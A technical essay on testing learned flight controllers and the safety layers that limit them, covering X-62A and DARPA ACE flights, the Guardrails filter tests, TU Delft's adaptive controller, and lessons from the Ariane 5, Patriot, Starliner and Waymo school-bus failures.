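The Air Force Research Laboratory describes 12 flights with learned controllers between 1 and 16 December 2022. Its own controllers flew against a simulated opponent from beyond visual range. Controllers from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, flew close-range manoeuvres against computer-generated opponents. The aircraft and its motion were real, so these were closed-loop tests, but the opponents could not collide with it.

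Public accounts give few details of the stages before these flights. The teams trained the controllers in simulation. A second version of Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, quotes a laboratory director who lists a digital test environment, the X-62A, and then flights of uncrewed aircraft for final validation. None of these accounts describes a hardware-in-the-loop stage for the X-62A. ACE had also planned a stage with smaller aircraft, but the Australian defence magazine ADBR quotes the programme's manager, Ryan Hefron, as saying that ACE skipped it and saved a year or more.

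Hefron said the flights had no major problems but showed "some differences compared to simulation-based results", as he expected. He didn't say what the differences were or how large they were, so outsiders can't estimate the gap between simulation and flight or tell whether the missing stage would have revealed it earlier.

Engineers could swap one team's controller for another's in minutes. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory says the trips sped up the work further. The team could fly a controller, change it based on the flight data and fly the new version within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems. In *U.S. Air Force Secretary Kendall Flies in AI-Piloted X-62A VISTA* (2024), Lockheed Martin also credits the aircraft's software architecture, which lets engineers change programs quickly.

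In September 2023, an ACE controller flew an F-16 in a dogfight against a human pilot in another F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, a safety pilot would have had little more than a second at that distance to notice and correct a mistake.

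Kohler reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Even if all 21 flights had gone without a failure, they would rule out only failure rates above 13 per cent per flight, at 95 per cent confidence, and the software changed so much that the flights can't be counted as 21 tests of a single version.

Kohler also reports that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but it covers only those flights and only the switch that the pilots operate. The public accounts don't give the number of automatic trips.

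### Missile evasion in 2026

In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that its own learned controller had flown the X-62A in a missile-evasion exercise called Have Remy. According to The Aviationist, students at the Test Pilot School defined the scenario, and the company trained the controller in hours on what it describes as billions of simulated missions. The students tried the controller in a detailed F-16 simulator before flying it on the aircraft, and engineers then made corrections within hours.

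The company says that the students flew over 100 test points, and that these demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer". A test point is one planned manoeuvre or condition, and a single flight can include many of them. The Aviationist notes that it is unclear whether the team went through development, training and flight once or repeatedly. Lockheed Martin's statement, as The Aviationist reports it, includes no success rate, comparison of simulated and real scores, or count of trips, so readers cannot check the claim of robustness.

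During the exercise, the students gave feedback on software that monitors how closely a controller's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. The company could supply the missing evidence by publishing those measurements, which would let other engineers check the claim.

### The case for relying on the limit layer

These programmes flew controllers after far less testing than an airliner's flight computer would need. Gray called the controllers "completely unproven robots", but said every test counted as "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than flying an F-16 normally. The justification is that the trips protect the aircraft whatever the controller does.

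Hobbs and colleagues explain that conventional verification of an autonomous controller might take hundreds of billions of hours of testing, which is impractical. A separate protection system can be completely independent of the controller, so engineers can design the controller for performance and leave safety to the protection system. They then need to verify the protection system, which rarely changes, instead of a network that may change between flights on the same day.

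In numbers, let q be the chance that a candidate heads for a dangerous state during a flight, and let r be the chance that the limit layer fails to save the aircraft when this happens. The chance of an accident by this route is

q · r

If a poor candidate heads for danger on one flight in five and the layer fails one time in 100,000, the accident rate is one in 500,000 flights. Even if testers replaced the candidate every day and every new one headed for danger on every flight, the rate would be no worse than one in 100,000.

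But r also needs evidence. By the zero-failure bound, 299 successful trips would show only that r is at most 1 per cent. To show that it is at most one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 successful trips, far more than a single research aircraft is likely to accumulate. The case for the layer must therefore rest mostly on its simplicity. Unlike a neural network, a rule that compares a reading with a limit is simple enough for engineers to review, feed false readings on the ground, and check that it disconnects the controller.

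r can also change with the candidate, as the descent example shows. A layer that has always worked with human pilots and conventional autopilots might fail more often with a network that approaches limits faster or from unusual attitudes.

### A protected aircraft and an unproven controller

Even if the trips work perfectly, they establish only that the aircraft will return, which is little evidence that the controller can do its job. Suppose a candidate flies 100 engagements, trips in 20 and wins 72 of the other 80. Its success rate is 90 per cent among completed engagements, but its true rate is 72 per cent, because the controller didn't finish the 20 engagements that ended in a trip.

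Trips also remove the most informative part of a run, because testers can't see whether the controller would have recovered or crashed after the layer disconnected it. If trips occur mainly in the hardest situations, the remaining data come mainly from the easy ones. The pass rule needs a maximum number of trips, and testers need to report trips along with the starting conditions, just as they need to log the commands that a clamp changes.

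A controller that relies on the trips during testing may go into service without them. The Air Force wants to apply what it learns on the X-62A to uncrewed aircraft, which have no safety pilot and may have different limits. A low accident rate on the X-62A would not carry over to such an aircraft, although a low trip rate might.

A trusted layer can justify flying a candidate earlier, and those flights provide data that no simulator can. The candidate still needs to be tested before service, because a low value of r gives no information about q.

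### Guardrails: sharing control near a limit

A trip takes all control away at once, so it is poorly suited to long periods of flight near a limit. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a more gradual safety layer on the X-62A. Their software, Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with a safe backup command and gives the backup more weight as the aircraft nears a limit.

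The software repeatedly predicts what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began immediately. The backup is a level 180-degree turn, to the left or right, whichever is shorter. The software finds the smallest margin to any limit during the predicted turn and also checks that the aircraft would complete it. The result is a single number h, which is zero at the edge of the set of states from which the backup still works. The weight of the backup is

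λ = e^(−βh) when h is positive, and 1 otherwise

where β sets how sharply the backup takes over. The aircraft receives

(1 − λ) · (pilot's command) + λ · (backup command)

With β = 1, the backup's weight is 5 per cent at h = 3 and 50 per cent at h = 0.7. Suppose the pilot commands a left roll at 40 degrees a second, towards a forbidden area, while the backup commands a right roll at 10 degrees a second. At λ = 0.5, the aircraft still rolls left, but only at 15 degrees a second. At λ = 0.9, it rolls right at 5 degrees a second.

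The states from which the backup works form an invariant set, as described in the section on proofs. Many barrier-function filters also need a formula for how the margin changes with each state variable. Guardrails needs only the predicted turn, which makes it practical for an aircraft model with eight state variables.

Guardrails also applies the command limits when it predicts a turn, so its predictions never depend on a harder turn than the limits allow. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* that clamping a filter's output can void its formal guarantee. The filter may have calculated that only a very hard turn will avoid a boundary, and the clamp then weakens that turn.

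### Fourteen test points in five flights

A pilot completed 14 test points over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. Many of the test points involved deliberate attempts to break the limits. The altitude limits were 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and the load limits were 0.2 and 4 g, where 1 g is the load in level flight. Some tests also used a geofence, an invisible boundary that the aircraft must not cross.

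| Limits | What the pilot tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Load | pulling hard on the stick | the load briefly passed the limits by fractions of a g |
| Altitude | climbing through the ceiling, then descending through the floor | the aircraft stayed between them |
| Geofence | flying straight at it, then rolling towards it for about 25 seconds | the aircraft turned and flew parallel to it |
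| Geofence and altitude floor | reaching both at about the same time, nose down | the aircraft banked and pulled up, keeping within both |
| Geofence, altitude and load | repeated attempts, over ten minutes in one test | position and altitude stayed within limits, with small load overshoots |

In the altitude test, λ stayed below 1, so the pilot always had some control. When the pilot turned away from a limit, λ fell quickly and the aircraft responded normally. At the geofence, λ came close to 1 and the pilot had almost no influence while trying to roll towards the fence.

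The aircraft also bounced gently up and down near the altitude limits as the pilot kept pushing against them. Each time the backup moved it away, the pilot regained influence and moved it back. A larger weight for the backup would have reduced the bouncing, but Singletary and colleagues wanted to leave the pilot more control. The software also began to intervene relatively far from the floor, which would deny useful airspace to a controller that needed it.

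Some tests involved rapid losses of speed. Guardrails didn't control speed, and its model had no equation for it. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The losses of speed illustrate a general weakness of limit layers, which protect only against dangers that someone has turned into a limit.

### Why the load passed the clamp

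Guardrails handled load differently from altitude and position. It simply clamped the commanded load to between 0.2 and 4 g. According to the model, this was enough. If N is the actual load and u is the commanded load, the model says

dN/dt = (u − N) / τ

where τ is a constant that sets the speed of response. The load moves towards the command quickly at first and slows as the gap closes. It never passes the command, so if u stays within the limits and N starts within them, N stays within them too.

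On the real aircraft, the measured load lagged behind the command and then overshot the limits by fractions of a g. The type of lag in the equation can't cause an overshoot. Singletary and colleagues explain that the real actuators behave in more complicated ways than the model, so the load can go past the command.

This can happen in a slightly richer model, where the load behaves like a weight on a damped spring with a damping ratio of 0.7. The load then overshoots any sudden change in the command by about 4.6 per cent of that change. When the command jumps from 1 to 4 g, the load peaks at 4.14 g. Clamping the command at 3.86 g would keep the peak just below the 4 g limit. Singletary and colleagues propose either this kind of margin or a better actuator model with the limit applied to the load itself.

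The overshoots were small compared with the loads the pilot requested. But the paper reports that the software succeeded on all 14 test points and satisfied the limits in every test. If the pass rule had treated load as a hard constraint, the runs with overshoots would have failed. The testers needed to state the permitted overshoot before the flights for "100 per cent success" to have a clear meaning.

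### What changes when a network flies

A human flew all these tests. The X-62A can fly under a learned controller, and Singletary and colleagues present Guardrails as suitable for one, but they have not shown this in flight. A hostile pilot is a good test because random commands would rarely push so persistently against a limit. But a network could behave differently from a pilot, for instance by reversing its command on every tick. With a network flying, there would also be no reason to leave the pilot some control near the limits, so engineers might choose a stronger blend and would then have to repeat the tests.

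A learned controller can also work against a safety filter. Raguse, Kracke and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*, study a network that corrects for differences between an aircraft's expected and actual motion. When a safety filter changes a command, the aircraft doesn't move as expected, and the network may try to cancel the difference as if it were another disturbance. The researchers solve this by including the filter's change in the expected motion, so the network doesn't try to correct for it. They evaluated this on an aircraft model, not in flight.

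### A controller that learns during the flight

Engineers trained each of the X-62A's controllers before take-off, whereas the controller on TU Delft's research aircraft, a Cessna Citation II business jet, started every trial with no training and no model of the aircraft. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws…*, report 21 trials in November 2022 and August 2023. The long-term aim is a controller that can relearn how to fly after damage or a fault.

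The controller uses reinforcement learning but isn't a neural network. In the first successful trial, the elevator followed preset movements for 20 seconds while the software fitted a simple local model to the aircraft's response. The software then spent 40 seconds learning a control rule from that model, and in the last 40 seconds it tried to follow a changing pitch-rate command. A later version kept updating the model and the rule throughout.

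Testing such a controller on the ground is awkward because the rule that will fly the aircraft doesn't exist yet. Engineers can test only the learning procedure. A companion paper, Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, describes how they did this:

1. They ran the controller with a detailed simulation of the Citation on an ordinary computer.
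2. They converted the controller to C code and checked that it behaved like the original.
3. They ran the code in real time against a real-time version of the simulated aircraft.
4. They connected it to the real aircraft on the ground, read the sensors and sent dummy commands to the actuators.

In simulation, tracking was worse at low speed, so the team made one setting depend on air pressure and speed. They also used a search program to look for the worst combination of modelling errors, such as a shifted centre of gravity or control surfaces 10 per cent weaker than expected. They then retuned the controller for that combination. Searching for the worst case is more demanding than drawing errors at random, but it covers only the errors and ranges that the engineers specify.

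The companion paper lists 15 requirements and marks four as unchecked: learning in wind and turbulence, the quality of the response (including overshoot), tolerance of an engine failure, and the aircraft's handling qualities. Emergencies such as engine failure motivate the project, so the flights were an early step towards its goal.

### Five failures in 21 trials

Before each flight, the team agreed with the pilots on the available airspace. Each trial had to be long enough for the software to learn, but short enough to stay within that airspace and the limits of the aircraft's equipment. The landing gear and flaps also imposed a maximum speed. The controller rotated the aircraft about only one axis at a time.

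Sixteen trials met the design specifications and five did not:

| Campaign | Axis | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | pitch | the fitted model had reversed signs, and the aircraft flew abnormally |
| November 2022 | pitch | the fitted model had reversed signs, and so did the commands |
| November 2022 | roll | the response oscillated, and the model predicted poorly |
| November 2022 | roll | the aircraft left level flight after the first learning phase |
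| August 2023 | roll | the same, because the learning phase was too short |

A reversed sign is serious because a controller that has the elevator's effect backwards pushes the nose further in the wrong direction when it tries to correct an error. This happened twice in the first four trials despite the ground tests.

All five failures occurred in the ten trials with learning in separate phases, and none in the 11 with continuous learning. If the failures had fallen at random among the 21 trials, all five would have landed in the first ten only about once in 80 times, so the improvement is probably real. The team had also adjusted the learning time and test signals by the time of the continuous-learning trials, and either change could have contributed. Eleven successes rule out only failure rates above 24 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

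The criterion for success is also somewhat loose. One trial counts as a success even though the response oscillated and the learning phase was too short, and the results table gives no numerical threshold.

The last trials tested adaptation. The controller followed roll commands with the landing gear down and with the flaps at 15 and 40 degrees, although it oscillated slightly at 40. But each time, the pilots changed the configuration and steadied the aircraft before they switched the controller on, and it learned from scratch. The trials therefore show that the procedure can learn to control the aircraft in several configurations, but not that it can cope when the aircraft changes suddenly while the controller is on, as it would after a fault.

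This project was less ambitious than the X-62A's, but its record is more useful because it published every trial with the reason for each failure. Other engineers can see which design failed and how often.

### Hazards outside the controller and the filter

Hobbs and colleagues studied a hypothetical test, called Have Leash, before anyone had built the system for it. A neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a human-controlled lead aircraft. A filter would prevent collisions with the lead and keep the wingman inside a geofence. The safety trips of a test aircraft such as the X-62A would surround both the network and the filter, and a safety pilot would be on board.

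In Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, analysts start from the accidents to avoid and examine every command and piece of feedback that passes between the people, aircraft and software. They ask whether each could cause harm if it is missing, given in the wrong situation, badly timed, or too long or short. The method can reveal dangers that exist even when every component works as designed.

The conditions for the test show how much safety depends on something other than the network and its filter:

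| Hazard | What the test relies on |
|---|---|
| Hitting the ground | a minimum altitude set before the flight |
| Another aircraft entering the area | the safety pilot, who takes over until it is far enough away |
| Darkness or poor visibility | flying only by day and in good weather |
| Unexpected movement by the lead | a planned manoeuvre, which the lead must follow closely |
| Flying to and from the test area | a human pilot |

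A perfect record in this test would therefore not show that the network and filter could operate at night, in cloud or near other traffic. An operator who wanted to use them in those conditions would need another protection against each hazard and evidence that it works.

The collision filter might also need a trial run. In Have Raider, an earlier test of automatic formation flying on VISTA, the collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have intervened, and the safety pilot was the main protection. Shadow running a limit layer in this way can reveal false alarms and missed dangers before anyone relies on it.

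Independent layers can still rely on the same information. Hobbs and colleagues also plan early flights in which a simulated lead sends its position to the wingman. If a real lead later sent a wrong position, the network would steer towards the wrong place, and the filter would keep the wingman clear of that place instead of the real aircraft. The wingman could then fly into the lead without breaking any limit on its own speed, load or altitude, and the safety pilot, looking out of the window, might be the only protection left.

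## Accident investigations of systems that had passed their tests

The best-documented failures of control systems that had passed their tests involve hand-written software, such as the guidance units of the Ariane 5 rocket, the tracking program of the Patriot missile battery and the flight software of the Starliner capsule. These failures matter for learned controllers because much of the fault lay in the testing. Tests with wrong limits, short runs or stand-in hardware can hide a fault in a neural network just as well. Investigators also had the code and could question the engineers, so they could work out what the tests had missed in far more detail than is possible from the published accounts of fusion and aircraft trials.

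### Ariane 5: a guidance unit qualified without its new trajectory

The first Ariane 5 broke up on 4 June 1996, 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. It carried two guidance units, one active and one on standby, which measured the rocket's attitude and speed for the computer that steered the nozzles. Both units had the same hardware and software, and engineers had taken the design almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

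The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to a routine that aligns the inertial reference unit before launch. The routine has no use in flight, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so the launch team could stop the countdown in its last seconds and resume without another alignment, which takes at least 45 minutes. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the engineers left it in to keep the software the same on both rockets.

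The routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. If the number grew in proportion to speed, it would have been about 6,600 at the same point in an Ariane 4 flight as when it reached 32,767 on Ariane 5. Ariane 4 could have flown hundreds of times without coming near the limit.

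| Seconds after ignition command | What happened |
|---|---|
| 36.7 | the number overflowed in the standby unit, which shut down |
| about 36.75 | the active unit failed in the same way and sent out diagnostic data |
| shortly afterwards | the main computer read the diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to their extreme position |
| 39 | the rocket, now at more than 20 degrees to the airflow, broke up and destroyed itself |

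The engineers had designed the units to shut down after any software error because they were thinking of random hardware faults, which a healthy backup can handle. The shutdown acted as a safety trip, but the backup had the same fault and had already failed.

They had also noticed that conversions could overflow. An analysis found seven variables at risk, and they protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent, reasoning that these variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data.

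The tests of the unit were rigorous and went beyond the environmental conditions expected on Ariane 5. But nobody ran it through an Ariane 5 countdown and trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification. The team then ran many closed-loop simulations of whole flights, including flights with equipment failures and unusual atmospheric conditions. Much of the equipment in these simulations was real, but software models replaced the two guidance units.

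The original plan had been to connect the real units and feed them simulated sensor signals. In 1992, the team dropped this plan for four reasons:

- the units should already have been fully qualified by their own tests
- the test electronics couldn't produce signals precise enough for the navigation software
- engineers could simulate failures of a model, but not of the real unit
- the unit worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6

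The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the team had the wrong priority. In its view, a less precise simulation with the real units would have been better, since engineers could check precision separately by analysis. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the flight's trajectory and reproduced the whole failure.

The unit's own tests left out the trajectory, and the system tests left out the unit because it had already passed its own, so no test covered the two together. In its response, *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency promised to use real equipment wherever possible and to make successive tests overlap on purpose. Engineers who move a learned controller through simulation, hardware-in-the-loop and live runs need the same overlap, because a stage that relies on the previous one also misses whatever that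 one left out.

### Patriot: an error that grew with running time

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery protecting the air base didn't engage it. The US General Accounting Office's report *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) attributes the failure to the way the battery's computer converted time.

When the radar detects a missile, the computer predicts where the missile will appear next and looks only in a small area around that point, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the program converted the count to seconds using only 24 bits. A tenth has no exact binary form, so each one came out about 0.000000095 seconds short. The loss is tiny, but the clock counts 36,000 tenths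 an hour:

| Hours since start | Clock error, seconds | Shift of the range gate, metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, the range gate has moved so far that the radar searches in the wrong place, and the Patriot battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

The designers expected a Patriot to run for only a few hours in one place and to shoot at aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour. A Scud flies at about 3,750. The gate's shift is proportional to both running time and target speed, so running longer and tracking a faster target multiplied the shift. After four hours of running, the gate would have shifted about 11 metres for an aircraft at 1,500 miles an hour, less than a tenth of the shift at which the system loses a Scud.

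GAO doesn't say how long the prewar tests ran. It mentions an endurance test, but the project office ran it after the accident. The report shows that the battery ran far longer than its designers had expected. We can reasonably infer, but not confirm, that the earlier tests were too short to reveal the fault.

The error depends only on the clock count, so instead of running the system for 100 hours, testers could have set the count to 3.6 million tenths of a second and tracked a simulated Scud for a few seconds. Butler and Finelli describe this method, in which short runs start from states that occur late in service. To use it here, the testers would have had to recognize that the clock was part of the starting state.

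The Army also had a warning. On 11 February, it received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. According to Patriot officials, the system can't track a Scud at a shift of 50 per cent, and a simple proportion gives the time limit:

8 · 50/20 = 20 hours

Nobody used the data to work this out before the attack. Officials assumed that other users ran their batteries for shorter periods. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without specifying how long that meant. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the system every few hours would have reset the clock, and a restart took at most 90 seconds.

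If testers have covered only eight hours of running time, the limit layer should enforce eight hours as a production limit by restarting the system or handing over to another controller. At Dhahran, officials had only assumed how long the system would run, and the crew had no way of knowing that they had passed that time.

### Starliner: a mission tested in pieces

Boeing's Starliner capsule took off on an uncrewed test flight to the International Space Station on 20 December 2019. After separating from its Atlas 5 rocket, it should have fired its engines to reach a stable orbit, but it missed the burn because its mission clock was wrong. NASA explains that the capsule had copied the time from the rocket before the last part of the countdown, when the rocket sets the correct time. According to SpaceNews, the clock was 11 hours off. Controllers on the ground commanded the burn instead, but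 the capsule used so much fuel that it could no longer dock, and it landed two days later.

Most of the public detail about the tests comes from John Mulholland, Boeing's programme manager, rather than from the investigators. Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems* reports that he said Boeing had tested the mission in pieces because a single run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours. The joint simulation with the rocket's maker ended when the capsule separated from the rocket. The missed burn was due about half an hour after lift-off, so running the simulation for a few more minutes would have revealed the fault.

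Even a thorough separate test of the next phase can miss this kind of fault. If the testers start a run after separation and set its clock to the correct time, the burn happens on schedule and the run passes. The launch run also passes, because nothing in it depends on the wrong time. The failure appears only when the end state of one phase becomes the starting state of the next. UniLab warns of the same problem when a robot is reset to a stable pose before each run.

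After the missed burn, engineers searched the rest of the software and found a second fault. The capsule's service module, which carries the engines, separates from the crew module before re-entry and has to steer away from it. The service module's propulsion controller needs one table of thrusters and valves while the modules are joined and another after they separate, but its interface documents listed only the first. If the engineers hadn't found the error, the service module could have struck the crew module and damaged its heat shield.

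Boeing's tests had missed this because the real propulsion controller was in New Mexico for a thruster test when engineers tested that part of the software. They used an emulator, a program that imitates the controller, which also lacked the correct table. By the time of the flight, the real controller was back in the laboratory. Engineers reran the separation sequence on it, found the error and, according to SpaceNews, sent corrected software to the capsule about three hours before landing.

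An emulator written from the same documents as the software is a poor check on those documents. If they omit a requirement, both programs will probably omit it too, and their outputs will still match. The second simulators described in the first section also have this weakness when their developers copy the same robot description file.

NASA classed Starliner's first flight as a "high visibility close call", and the review team first listed 61 corrective actions for the two software faults. The final list had 80 recommendations, including 21 on testing and simulation. ClickOrlando's *NASA closes investigation into Boeing Starliner's botched first spaceflight* (2020) reports that the recommendations include a complete test run before every flight, with as much real flight hardware as possible. The full list is not public, as New Atlas notes, so outsiders can't check how the investigators ranked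 the causes.

Boeing lengthened its tests. Ex Terra's *Software Milestone Achieved by Starliner Team* describes rehearsals of more than 100 hours before both the second uncrewed flight, which succeeded in 2022, and the first flight with astronauts. NASA later declared the crewed flight a Type A mishap, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026) lists hardware failures and gaps in qualification among the causes. Long rehearsals in a software laboratory are a good way to find timing errors, but they don't show how thrusters and other hardware behave in space.

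### School buses and driverless cars

In the case closest to a learned controller, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo's driving system relies heavily on machine learning, but the US safety agencies have not said whether the fault was in a learned part. Waymo says it knows of no resulting injuries. The main investigations are still open, unlike the three described above.

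*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car without a safety driver stopped at a side street beside a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, close to children who were getting off. Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by then and was adding about 2 million a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

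NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* covers Waymo software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to the release of 5 November. The starting date suggests that an update introduced the fault, in which case the new version handled school buses worse than the one it replaced. Waymo finished installing the correction on 17 November, according to CarComplaints' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school* quotes the company's claim that the correction made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

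The violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation board, describes one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The automated car correctly stopped for a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

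On that occasion, the software had stopped the car and sent the right query, but the human assistant gave the wrong answer. The software would have passed a test in which the assistant always answered correctly. If the car sent a query at every stopped bus and assistants were wrong 1 per cent of the time, it would pass 1 in 100 buses illegally even with perfect software, unless it could reject an answer that contradicted its own sensors. The closed-loop test should therefore include the people who advise a controller, and the scenario distribution should include their mistakes.

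In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the correction had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after November 2025, when Waymo said the correction was complete. The correction therefore didn't remove the problem, but it may still have reduced it. The faulty software was in use for about 13 weeks before the correction, and the new inquiry opened about 50 weeks after it. If the count covers both periods, an unchanged weekly rate would put about 80 per cent of the incidents after the correction. If the true share was 60 per cent, the weekly rate fell by more than half. School holidays and changes in mileage would alter these figures.

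Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026. That period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record and report the violation, so citations can fall without an equal fall in violations.

The NTSB's preliminary report gives the date and size of the recall but doesn't describe how Waymo tested the correction. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company tried it on new encounters with buses or mostly replayed recorded ones, which is an easier test. An earlier Waymo recall notice about collisions with gates and chains, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, lists the cause only as "NR". The NTSB's final report may describe the testing, but in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expects it to take 12 to 24 months.

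The known violations show why a large mileage is weak evidence about a rare situation. Reuters lists 19 in Austin and six in Atlanta. If all 25 happened in the roughly 15 weeks between the August release and early December, when the fleet drove about 30 million miles, there was one recorded violation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, testers who sampled ordinary driving at random would need about 3.6 million miles for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. They could learn much more from a few hundred encounters with stopped school buses. Neither agency's report gives the number of such encounters in service, which is needed to calculate how often the cars fail.

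### Evidence that begins with a failure

Investigators examine systems that failed, so their reports can't show how often a test method works. Suppose 100 projects test with an emulator and 100 with the real hardware, and one project in each group has an accident. Investigators of the emulator project's accident might correctly find that the emulator hid the fault, but their investigation wouldn't show that both methods had the same accident rate. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board mentions that reviews in a programme of that size catch thousands of problems, none of which leads to a public report.

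Investigations provide much stronger evidence about the cause of a particular failure. The Ariane investigators reproduced the failure with the original software, and Boeing's engineers reproduced the thruster error on the real controller. GAO examined the Patriot's program and repeated the key calculations. The agencies have published no comparable reconstruction of the school-bus cases, so it would be premature to blame the whole series on the training, the tests or the remote assistants.

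### Which causes carry over to a neural network

The problem of testing with stand-in hardware applies most directly to learned controllers, because the fault that the hardware hides is outside the controller. An emulator with the wrong thruster table would mislead the testers of a neural network as it would those of a conventional controller.

Learned controllers can also be tested under the wrong limits, and a network may give less warning when conditions exceed them. Ariane's guidance software at least detected that a number was out of range, although its response was disastrous. A network given a speed five times higher than any in its tests will usually just return another command. The protection layer that Subbotin and colleagues suggest for tokamaks would guard against this by taking over outside the range of familiar conditions. But a layer that checks each input separately won't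 catch an unfamiliar combination of familiar values, such as high speed at low altitude when the tests covered each only separately.

A network that uses only the current sensor readings has no internal clock that can drift. But many controllers also receive averages, filtered signals or their own earlier outputs, and some networks keep an internal memory from one tick to the next. Late in a shift, any of these can take values that never appeared in short runs. An identical backup would not protect against the resulting errors, just as it did not on Ariane, because two copies of a network give the same wrong command for the same input.

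The specific programming mistakes are less relevant to learned controllers. An unprotected number conversion or a missing table can still occur, but mainly in the code around the network. The board's first recommendation was to switch off the alignment routine after lift-off, but engineers can't easily switch off an unwanted behaviour that is spread across thousands of weights.

A learned controller is also harder to repair. Boeing's engineers could correct one table during a two-day flight, but a fault in a neural network would have meant retraining it and restarting the count of clean runs.
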